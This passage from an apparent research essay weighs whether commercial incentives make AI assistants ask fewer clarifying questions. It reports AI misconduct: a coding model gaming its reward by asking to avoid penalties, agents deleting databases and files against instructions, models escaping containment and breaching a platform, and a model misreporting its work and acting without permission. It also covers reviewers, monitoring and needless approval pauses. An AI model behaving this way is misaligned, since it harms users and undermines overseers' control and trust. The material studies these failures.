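Retention, such as the share of users who return after a month, should reflect annoyance at both questions and wrong guesses, but it is slow and hard to measure precisely. If 40% of users normally return and extra questions would change that by 0.2 percentage points, the experiment would need about 960,000 users in each half, by a common rule of thumb (16 × *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the difference). The largest AI companies have that many users, but a small one doesn't and will probably rely on faster measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

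The effect of asking on task completion depends on when the company measures it. An agent that has paused for information, as some did in *AM-Bench*, might finish the task once someone replies.

The average number of turns to resolution depends on *w*, the probability of a wrong guess, and *k*, the number of extra turns it takes to fix one. Guessing takes 1 + *wk* turns on average, while asking takes 2 if the answer settles the matter. Asking therefore shortens the conversation only when *wk* is greater than 1. That can't happen if one extra turn fixes any mistake. If a fix takes three extra turns, asking is shorter on average once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds one in three. This measure also counts a two-word answer the same as a long, irritated correction.

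Customer-service departments often track the share of cases a bot closes without help from staff. A clarifying question can raise that share by helping the bot find the right order or policy. Passing a case to an employee when the bot is unsure, as deference requires, always lowers it. Customers who give up can count as closed cases too, which makes a bot that guesses badly look better than it is.

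The most consistent pressure against asking comes from the aim of having assistants work unattended for longer. Even a useful clarifying question ends the unattended stretch if it comes in the middle of a job, and so does a permission request.

Whether a clarifying question helps a company financially depends on how customers pay. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and each one uses computing power that the company pays for. If a coding job takes 200,000 tokens and has a 20% chance of having to be redone from scratch, guessing wastes 40,000 tokens on average. A question that uses 2,000 tokens and removes that risk saves 38,000. If customers pay a flat monthly fee, the company keeps the saving. If they pay by the token, the company sells 38,000 fewer tokens on average, so in the short run it earns more when the assistant guesses.

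### Questions that keep people talking

A company that tracks messages or minutes per user has a reason to want more questions from its assistant, but mostly follow-up offers, which add exchanges without preventing any. A clarifying question also adds an exchange, but it may prevent several rounds of correction.

The additions can compound because each accepted offer leads to another answer, which can end with another offer. If users accept a fraction *a* of offers, each original answer produces this many extra exchanges on average:

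*a + a² + a³ + … = a / (1 − a)*

With 20% acceptance, conversations grow by a quarter. With 50%, they double in length.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3 Instant, a version of ChatGPT's most-used model released in March 2026, suggests that teaser-style follow-ups can backfire. TechRadar describes the model's teasers as a personality quirk and quotes "You'll never believe…" from OpenAI's list of examples. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* summarizes complaints on Reddit and other forums, where users called the teasers engagement-driven and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Forum posts can't show how many people left, but teasers that lengthen each conversation can still lose money if they drive people away. OpenAI cut back on them within weeks of the launch.

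Users' dislike of follow-up offers did change the product here. The same model's launch is more relevant to clarifying questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announces fewer refusals, caveats and "unnecessary dead ends", and attributes the changes to user feedback. The announcement concerns replies that lecture users or decline to help, but a model trained to avoid anything that delays the answer could also learn to avoid clarifying questions. Finding out whether that happened to GPT-5.3 Instant would require comparing it with its predecessor on ambiguous requests.

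### How thumbs-up ratings helped spoil GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, is the clearest public case of user feedback making an assistant worse. The update, which finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on the weight of each signal. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

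The same arithmetic could turn a model against asking. In an invented example, the main signal gives a clarifying question 0.7 and a guess 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.6. If *w* is the weight on thumbs, the question scores

*0.7(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.7 − 0.5w*

and the guess always scores 0.6. The question wins as long as thumbs count for less than 20% of the total. Above that, the guess wins, although the main signal still favors the question.

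OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its standard behavior tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, which compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage between a small group trying the new version and other users. The small group seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

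So favorable user metrics can outweigh the doubts of a company's own experts. It is less certain how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It also pointed to changes to memory and fresher data. It did not report training the same update without the ratings, which would have separated the causes.

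The case doesn't show whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make an assistant ask more clarifying questions or fewer. People who reward agreement might rate a question down because they didn't get the answer they wanted, or rate it up because they took it as a sign of attention. Ratings from the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment might have taught a model to ask more.

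By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, and later committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

A company would probably take longer to notice that its assistant asks too few questions than that it flatters users. Flattery is visible in the reply, and users posted examples of it. When an assistant guesses wrong about what a user meant, the reply looks like an ordinary answer, and a user who notices the mistake may blame their own wording. A company would have to test its assistant on ambiguous requests to find the problem, much as OpenAI had to add tests for flattery.

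### A coding model that learned to ask too often

Production feedback has also pushed a model toward asking. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor collected billions of tokens of interactions, turned users' responses into rewards, adjusted the model, tested it and released it again in about five hours.

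Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to users' code. The model learned that it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. A model with a 40% chance of success loses an average of 0.2 points by editing, so it does better by asking, even if the answer won't help. If its chances are no better after the answer, it does better by asking again.

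Cursor noticed in its monitoring that Composer's editing rate was falling, so it changed the reward to stop the decline. Without that change, the rate would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues say they want Composer to clarify ambiguous prompts and avoid over-eager edits, so they weren't trying to remove questions altogether. They don't report complaints from users about the questions.

This is close to the mechanism in the claim about commercial pressure, but importantly, user impatience plays no visible part. Cursor saw the editing rate fall as Composer asked more questions, and it trained the model to stop. Many of those questions were probably useless, since asking protected the model's score. Some may have been useful, because when an edit is likely to be rejected, the model often hasn't understood the request. The editing rate can't show whether the fix removed those questions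 too. To find out, Cursor would have to compare how often Composer asked about ambiguous prompts and clear ones before and after the change.

Two of Cursor's other measures are more favorable to asking questions. In A/B tests of an improved Composer 1.5, the persistence rate of the agent's edits in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Wrong guesses tend to lead to deleted edits and dissatisfied messages, so a question that prevents a wrong guess can improve the first two measures. But if the company calculates persistence by dividing surviving edits by attempted edits, a model can raise the ratio by attempting only easy edits. Counting surviving edits per request would prevent this.

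The article doesn't report what Composer's questions did to retention or sales, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o doesn't cover that either.

Longer jobs may change the incentives again. Most people who used Composer reacted within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours between visits from the user. Users would then give feedback less often, but on a complete result, so their feedback could reflect more of the damage from an early wrong guess. That would give the company more reason to train the assistant to ask good questions. But a question in the middle of such a job would also hold up the work for longer, which would give the company more reason to avoid asking.

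### Damage from agents that didn't ask

A company that removes too many of its assistant's questions risks harm to its users as well as poor ratings. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company moved to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. In the PocketOS case that Ji and colleagues cite, the harm also reached PocketOS's own customers.

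Lemkin had already instructed the agent to ask permission, so it didn't need to ask what he wanted. At PocketOS, asking whether it was working on the test system or the live one might have helped if the agent had recognized any doubt, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Separate databases and restricted access also protect against such mistakes, so these incidents can lead a company to add technical barriers without making its agent ask more.

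Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that from July 2026 onward, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while a third accessed the database of Australia's health system. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). In September, the company said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

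Clarifying questions have little to do with a model breaking out of a test environment, where the main remedies are containment and respect for boundaries. But the unauthorized actions in these incidents hurt the company itself, which had to interrupt its training.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. According to the article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

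Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that a model the company shelved fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model didn't check back for further directions.

The decision is strong evidence against the simplest version of the commercial argument, that a company will always prefer the agent that interrupts less. OpenAI gave up a more capable product at least partly because the product asked too little. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

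It is weaker evidence about how much OpenAI values asking in particular. The model had also become more deceptive, and the two faults make each other worse, since a user can't correct an unauthorized action that the agent conceals. The reports don't make clear whether either fault alone would have stopped the release. Acting without authorization is also a failure to ask permission, and a model that learned to request approval before using an outside service could still guess which of two customers the user meant.

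The case also supports part of the commercial argument, because the model came out of development better at working alone and worse at checking with its user. Training that rewards only finished tasks could cause both changes, because it gives no reward for stopping to ask. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the cause, and the two changes could have separate causes.

They don't have to go together. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. OpenAI therefore had a test for this kind of failure, saw one model improve on it and the next get worse, and acted on the result. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

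OpenAI has also accepted some interruptions in exchange for safety. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a system that monitors GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, such as destructive changes nobody requested. The system can pause or end the work, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may sometimes stop legitimate work. Monitoring protects against some unauthorized actions, but detecting a suspicious deletion doesn't show which files the user wanted to keep.

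A company can also reverse a voluntary decision. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

### Liability, customers' rules and oversight law

A company may have to pay compensation when its assistant guesses wrong. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the airline that used the chatbot had to pay it. A model's developer may therefore feel this pressure only indirectly, when business customers demand a more careful product.

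A newer European directive on product liability affects software makers more directly. It treats software as a product, covers the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone whose family photos an agent deleted could have a claim if the agent was defective. A business that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The directive doesn't set how often an agent must ask, but failing to ask before an irreversible deletion might help show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

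A business customer that requires a manager's signature on large payments will want an AI purchasing agent to stop for one, even if its employees dislike the delay. The person who chooses the product is often not the person who answers its requests, so the company selling it can have commercial reasons to include pauses that daily users would remove. Approval rules mostly call for permission requests rather than clarifying questions, so a manager can still approve a payment to the wrong Martin Lee if the agent never asked the employee which one to pay.

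Legal duties of human oversight have a similar limit. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can monitor, override and stop them. Giving a reviewer a stop button can satisfy much of this requirement, even if the system never asks a clarifying question. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The Act originally applied the requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

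### Who pays for a question and who pays for a guess

Every question inconveniences the user immediately. The harm from a wrong guess is rarer, may appear weeks later, and may fall on a colleague, a customer or a stranger. Even perfectly rational users therefore prefer fewer questions than would be best overall.

The rule for when to ask can take this into account. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong guess, *L* the total loss it causes, *c* the question cost, and *s* the share of the loss that the user bears and notices. Asking is worthwhile overall when *pL > c*, but the user benefits from it only when

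*p · s · L > c*

If a request has a 2% chance of a mistake that wastes 60 minutes in total, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so a half-minute question is worth asking. But if the user bears only 30% of the loss, the question saves them an expected 0.36 minutes, less than the half minute it takes. A company that gives users exactly what they want will then build an assistant that guesses. For the user to want the question, their share of the loss, *s*, would have to be at least 42%.

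The company's own metrics can lower *s* further. Over 1,000 such requests, asking every time produces 1,000 small interruptions, all of which appear in the logs, while guessing produces 20 mistakes. If users notice half of the mistakes and report half of the ones they notice, the company sees five. It could conclude that it was interrupting users 1,000 times to prevent five complaints.

A company's size gives it the strongest reason to want its assistant to ask. An accident that happens once in a million tasks will probably never happen to a given user, but a company whose agents perform 10 million tasks a day should expect ten a day. It therefore has more reason than any single user to take the risk seriously, and a better chance of learning which situations are dangerous. One well-publicized deletion can also lose it more business than thousands of mild annoyances. When the potential harm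 is severe, visible and easy to trace to the product, the company may want the assistant to ask more often than its users would like.

If an assistant misreads a request for a sales summary and a colleague spends an hour finding the error, nobody writes a news story, sues or files a bug report, and the user who made the request may never hear about it. Commercial pressure against asking is therefore likely to be strongest for small mistakes that harm someone other than the user, because they are unlikely to lower the user's ratings or cause a scandal.

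## What AI companies tell their models to do when unsure

OpenAI publishes a prompting guide with most of its major models. The guides describe how a model tends to behave and include sample instructions, or prompts, for developers who build products on it. These developers are paying customers, so the guides give some idea of what customers want changed. The advice on asking questions shifted several times between August 2025 and November 2026.

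### Advice to keep going

The August 2025 guide to GPT-5 included a prompt for developers who wanted fewer clarifying questions. The prompt instructed the agent never to hand work back because it was uncertain, but to research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue. OpenAI suggested in a cheat sheet for programmers that they tell the agent not to ask people to confirm or clarify its assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The agent was instead to act on the most reasonable assumption and document it after finishing.

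That reasoning works for a code edit the user can undo, but not for an email that has already gone out, and the sample prompt made no exception for sending email. The user also learns of the assumption only at the end, when the agent may already have spent two hours acting on a misreading of the request.

The main guide was more careful. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI advised developers to make the agent quicker to hand back a task for payments than for searches, and more cautious about deleting files than about searching text. The rule for when to ask leads to the same advice. OpenAI also recommended raising the model's reasoning effort to make it take more initiative. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later saw a similar effect in GPT-5.4-mini but treated it as a possible flaw.

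Cursor, which makes the Composer coding model, tested GPT-5 early and found that it sometimes asked unnecessary questions. The Decoder reports that Cursor reduced them by giving the model more precise information about users' preferences and about the product's undo and reject functions. The model then began making changes and submitting them for review instead of asking for approval first. A wrong guess is likely to do little harm if the user can reject the edit with one click, so giving the model this information was a better fix than forbidding questions.

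OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) contains the strongest wording. A sample prompt for coding agents tells the model to "be extremely biased for action" and to make the change when a directive is somewhat ambiguous. Under the same prompt, if the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, the model should also do x. This last instruction is riskier, because someone who asks for an opinion may want to hear the reasons before deciding. OpenAI offered the prompt because GPT-5.1 sometimes stopped working on long tasks before finishing them.

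In the same guide's example of an assistant that books restaurant tables, OpenAI tells the model to ask for a missing name or time rather than guess. The two instructions are compatible because the chances of guessing correctly differ. A coding agent that reads a slightly vague directive in the obvious way will usually be right. If a diner could plausibly want any of eight times, an assistant that picks one at random will be wrong seven times out of eight.

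By GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAI had moved closer to a general rule. In a sample prompt in its *Model guidance*, OpenAI tells the model to favor progress over clarification when a request is clear enough to attempt. It tells the model to ask only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk, and to keep the question narrow. The condition about changing the answer closely matches the value-of-information rule.

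OpenAI also advised developers to save words like "always" and "never" for things that must hold without exception, and to use decision rules for judgment calls such as when to ask for clarification. Its own GPT-5 prompt had used "never" in an instruction about asking for clarification. The GPT-5.5 guide treats asking as part of a product's "collaboration style", which developers can set. One of its two sample personalities asks only when necessary, while the other asks good questions when a problem is unclear and then becomes decisive.

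### A model designed to ask more

OpenAI went in the other direction with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists asking focused questions among the model's strengths. The model fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

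OpenAI used clarifying questions to sell its most expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, so it probably doesn't believe that customers simply dislike them. The announcement doesn't measure how often the model asks or how often the answers help, but it does include figures on related behavior. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that stays within the authorized target can still misunderstand what its user wants.

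OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives developers a more qualified account. The company says it designed the model to be a better collaborator, which makes the model more likely to ask when further input could materially change the result. It warns that the model may therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and keep going. Its advice on switching from older models has an entry for "unnecessary approval pauses", which refers developers to several prompts for more autonomy.

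One of those prompts tells the model to infer what the user wants from the conversation and finish the task, except for steps that are clearly destructive or irreversible. Another tells it to treat phrases such as "can you…" and "I want to…" as instructions to do the work. A third tells it to finish everything it is already authorized to do before asking, so that the user has a concrete result to approve. For example, an agent asked to publish a website should build the whole site and leave the user only the decision to publish.

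The third prompt begins by mentioning clarifying questions, but it suits permission requests much better. If the user only has to approve publication, the agent loses little by finishing the site first. But if the agent has misunderstood what the site is for, finishing first wastes more work. Suppose building the site takes two hours and there is a 30% chance the agent has misread the request. On average it will waste 36 minutes, which one early question could have saved. A finished draft can still be useful when the user can't say what they want until they see something, as with the participants in Tix's study who got better documents by revising them.

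Some of GPT-6 Astra's pauses come from instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, where developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to these files than earlier models were, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in them can make it stop early. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file and quote the line that made it pause. A user annoyed by such a pause may blame the model when the cause is a rule that a colleague added months earlier for a less careful model.

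### Assumptions that the user can reverse

GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, still tends to stop when it is unsure. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested remedy is a prompt that limits stopping to clarify to these cases:

- the scope of the task has changed significantly
- something concretely blocks the work
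- the user has to make a decision
- the next action is irreversible or destructive

In other cases, the agent should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The GPT-5 cheat sheet was written on the premise that the user could adjust things later, but the agent now has to check that an assumption is reversible before acting on it.

The prompt also tells the agent to make sure its steps are authorized. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra between the two guides, partly because the model was more likely to proceed without permission. That may have influenced the wording, although the GPT-6 guide had already made an exception for destructive steps.

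"A decision that the user needs to resolve" is the vaguest of the four exceptions, and it covers most of the clarifying questions worth asking. Under the prompt, the agent is supposed to make routine decisions itself, but it can easily mistake a matter of taste or priority for a routine detail. A developer who wants the agent to ask which customers count as "active" would do better to name that decision in the prompt. OpenAI similarly advises developers to specify which decisions need the user's input.

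### How reviewers reacted

Published reactions to GPT-6 Astra are more about its permission requests than its clarifying questions. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, calls the model "occasionally a little too cautious" but thinks OpenAI struck a good balance, because it works without constantly stopping for permission. When a service he had built went down while he was out, he messaged Astra "down, please fix" from his phone, and an hour later a friend told him it was working again.

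Shumer had reason to welcome some caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost every file on his computer, including company documents. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed were also more willing to be asked questions if an agent had misunderstood them before. But Shumer is only one reviewer, and he is unusually experienced, having built browser agents himself.

He also praises the model for writing in plain English. Previously, when he ran several agents, he had to reconstruct what each project was about "just to figure out what they're asking me". So the same number of questions can take much less of a user's time if they are easier to understand.

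Ronacher (2026) describes nearly the opposite experience in *Astra for Coding*. He set up a group of agents to develop a variant of the Python programming language, let the model decide how to organize the work, and left it alone for a weekend. The agents ran for 35 hours, used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing of value. He describes Astra as "relentless in its pursuit of completion" and suspects that its training rewarded success on long tasks but hardly punished bad code.

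Astra may have asked so little because Ronacher's setup gave it nobody to ask, and the two reviewers may have been using a model with the same habits. An agent that infers from its setup that nobody is watching, and so proceeds on its own assumptions, is doing roughly what OpenAI's announcement describes. The weekend shows that this can go badly even when no single assumption is irreversible, since Ronacher could delete all of the code but couldn't recover the tokens already used.

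OpenAI's own guide is better evidence that some customers found the questions excessive. A company usually writes instructions for stopping repeated approval requests only after its testers or customers have run into them. But the guide gives no figures, and "keeps asking for approval" again describes permission requests rather than clarifying questions.

Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra show that a model can be good at asking for permission but bad at clarifying what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback and writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose benchmark gave the model 37.6% for alignment, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and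 insurance tasks in which the model asks for permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data.

Both observations can be true, since a model can ask permission and still have misunderstood the request. Mowshowitz thinks the score suggests that alignment benchmarks measure the wrong things.

### What the models are supposed to do

The guides help developers adjust a model, while the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around a few broad values in October 2026, leaving more to the models' judgment, so the detailed rules below come from the October 2025 version.

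In that version, OpenAI (2025) warns against asking too much or too little. The assistant should assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person and avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". If a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should, if possible, give a safe guess or an answer that works under several readings, and state its assumptions or ask as appropriate. Agents should instead prioritize avoiding irreversible losses from a misunderstanding, such as a user losing every file on their desktop after saying "clean up my desktop".

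The assistant should be more inclined to ask before a high-stakes action if an instruction conflicts with what the user otherwise seems to want, if the user may have made a slip such as leaving out "not", or if it is unclear who wrote the instruction. An agent can detect these signs without reliably estimating its own chance of error, which agents often greatly underestimate.

For longer jobs, OpenAI wants the assistant and user to agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers what the agent may do, how much money, time and access it may use, and when it must pause. The scope should settle the most important uncertainties at the start and prevent needless interruptions later. OpenAI also warns that a scope can be too narrow, because users who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything. Similarly, Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often as requests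 accumulated.

The Model Spec applies this to the kind of tasks people give personal agents. In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant replies with a six-point list that includes the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and the assumption that the user prefers nonstop flights. It asks for corrections before booking anything. The user never gave a budget, so the list works as both a clarifying question and a permission request, and the user can settle every item in one reply.

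In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply proposes showing the list of newsletters first and archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a wrong guess easy to undo, much as LookOut avoided a question by opening the calendar at the most relevant week. But the assistant still asks whether the plan sounds good before acting. Under the GPT-6.2 prompt's standard, it could probably archive the emails immediately and tell the user.

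Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach to long autonomous tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and wants Claude to look for ways around the delay, such as asking someone a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It wants Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worthwhile.

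These documents describe how companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of the company's current models, and acknowledges that those models don't fully follow it. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something else. A sentence about avoiding trivial questions therefore doesn't show that any model asks the right number of questions.

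The Model Spec also forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI, and OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on its site. Keeping to this would rule out follow-up offers designed to prolong a conversation, but it would do much less to prevent a bias toward guessing. A model that guesses because users rated guesses more highly isn't pursuing revenue, and everyone who trained it may have believed they were serving users.

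### What the guidance shows about commercial pressure

Much of the advice fits the claim that companies discourage questions because customers dislike them. OpenAI wrote the GPT-5.1 guide after working with partners building products. Its sample prompt calls it "very bad" to leave the user waiting and make them say "please do it". Nearly every guide since August 2025 has included a prompt for fewer interruptions.

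Counting those prompts is a poor way to measure the trend, however, because they correct a model's default behavior. A model that asks too much will come with advice on making it ask less, but one that never asks may come with none, since developers might not notice the missing questions. OpenAI's most detailed instructions for suppressing questions, for example, accompany GPT-6 Astra, the model it had designed to ask more.

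Better guessing could also explain some of the advice. In the earlier example, where a mistake takes 10 minutes to fix and a question takes 1 minute, a model that misreads 20% of requests should ask, while one that misreads 5% should guess. But people also give better models longer jobs. If a mistake now wastes 60 minutes, the model that misreads 5% of requests would lose an average of 3 minutes by guessing, so it should ask. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra is another reason to doubt this explanation, since a model can get much better at solving problems without getting much better at understanding what its user wants.

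Developers also have different needs. A restaurant's booking assistant can ask the customer it is serving, but an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. OpenAI tells developers to adjust its prompts to the level of autonomy their application needs, and in the GPT-5.1 guide, one example calls for bold action and another for a question. Such varied advice is consistent with a company wanting to serve many kinds of customer.

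Other safeguards can also reduce the need for questions. Codex can use an automated reviewer that checks an agent's actions. OpenAI reports that, on an internal test of computer use designed to provoke misbehavior, the reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. A company with such a reviewer can reasonably let its agents stop less often before risky actions, but the reviewer, like monitoring, is no substitute for a clarifying question.

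If companies give this advice because models guess better, a model should produce about as many results that users wanted with the prompts for autonomy as without them. If they give it because customers are impatient, the prompts should save time but lead to more misunderstandings, especially ones that users are slow to notice. The guides don't compare the two conditions, but a researcher could run GPT-6.2 Astra on ambiguous requests with and without OpenAI's prompt and compare the results.

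The exceptions in the GPT-6.2 prompt protect well against deleted databases and unwanted purchases, which also damage the company. They protect less against small, reversible mistakes such as misreading a request for a sales summary, where stating the assumption helps only if the user reads it. The commercial incentive to ask is also weakest for such mistakes, so this is the prompt one would expect under commercial pressure. But a sensible engineer might write the same prompt without that pressure, since an agent that asked about every reversible detail would be too annoying to use.

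GPT-6 Astra is the clearest evidence against a steady trend toward fewer questions. OpenAI made its leading model ask more and advertised the change, and GPT-6.2 Astra kept at least some of the tendency to stop, so customers' dislike of interruptions evidently didn't decide the default.

The default may still determine what many people experience. It applies when developers leave it unchanged, but those who want fewer questions can paste in a few lines that OpenAI has already written. OpenAI doesn't let developers override the Model Spec's rules on irreversible side effects, but it lets them suppress most other questions. Users usually can't see these instructions, so when a product guesses wrong, they can't tell whether the model missed the ambiguity or the developer had told it not to ask.

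## Ways of asking that cost the user less

A developer who finds an agent's questions annoying can suppress them with a prompt. An agent can also make its questions less of a burden by choosing them better or asking them in a form that takes less of the user's time. To the extent that this works, the agent can defer to its users while annoying them less.

### Choosing questions worth answering

Bug reports often leave out details that a programmer needs. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask for them before a separate coding agent starts work. To find out which details matter, they had GPT-5 rewrite real reports from SWE-bench with some information removed. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Losing error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, seemed to lower it most, although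 the estimates for different kinds of information overlapped.

One study checked whether the original bug report contained an answer to each question a model asked. Someone who reports a bug can usually answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the middleware execution order?" As models asked more questions, the share that the report could answer fell and the agent's success rate leveled off, so the extra questions took up the user's time without improving the result.

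CLARITI's reward in training was the average of four scores for each set of questions:

1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that are neither generic nor repetitive.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the full report answers.
4. **Relevance:** how much the requested information tends to help the agent.

A set of questions that scored too low on one measure got no credit for the later ones. Checking redundancy first keeps a model from earning an easy reward for answerability by asking about something already in the report, since such questions are always answerable.

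| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs in a test of 250 reports, effectively a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. The full reports contained answers to only about 37% of its questions. When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of this version, and they still raised the success rate to 29.6%, so something else must also be involved.

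*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the possible answers to a question before the user sees it. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers but doesn't mention empty lists. CONTRA drafts a question with two plausible answers, such as returning zero or reporting an error. It drops the question if the answer wouldn't concern how the program should behave, or if the request already settles the matter. Otherwise, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree on it, which guards against a bug in one of them. If the outputs for the two answers differ on any input, here the empty list, CONTRA keeps the question. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, skipping any that earlier answers make unnecessary.

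CONTRA applies the condition from the value-of-information rule that a question has no value unless some answer would change the action. Across four models, 45% of its questions matched one that the benchmark listed as necessary, and they covered 38% of the necessary questions. Its F1 score was 41.2, compared with 27.3 for the best alternative. But the finished programs hardly improved. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% passed their tests, compared with 56.1% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's pass rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

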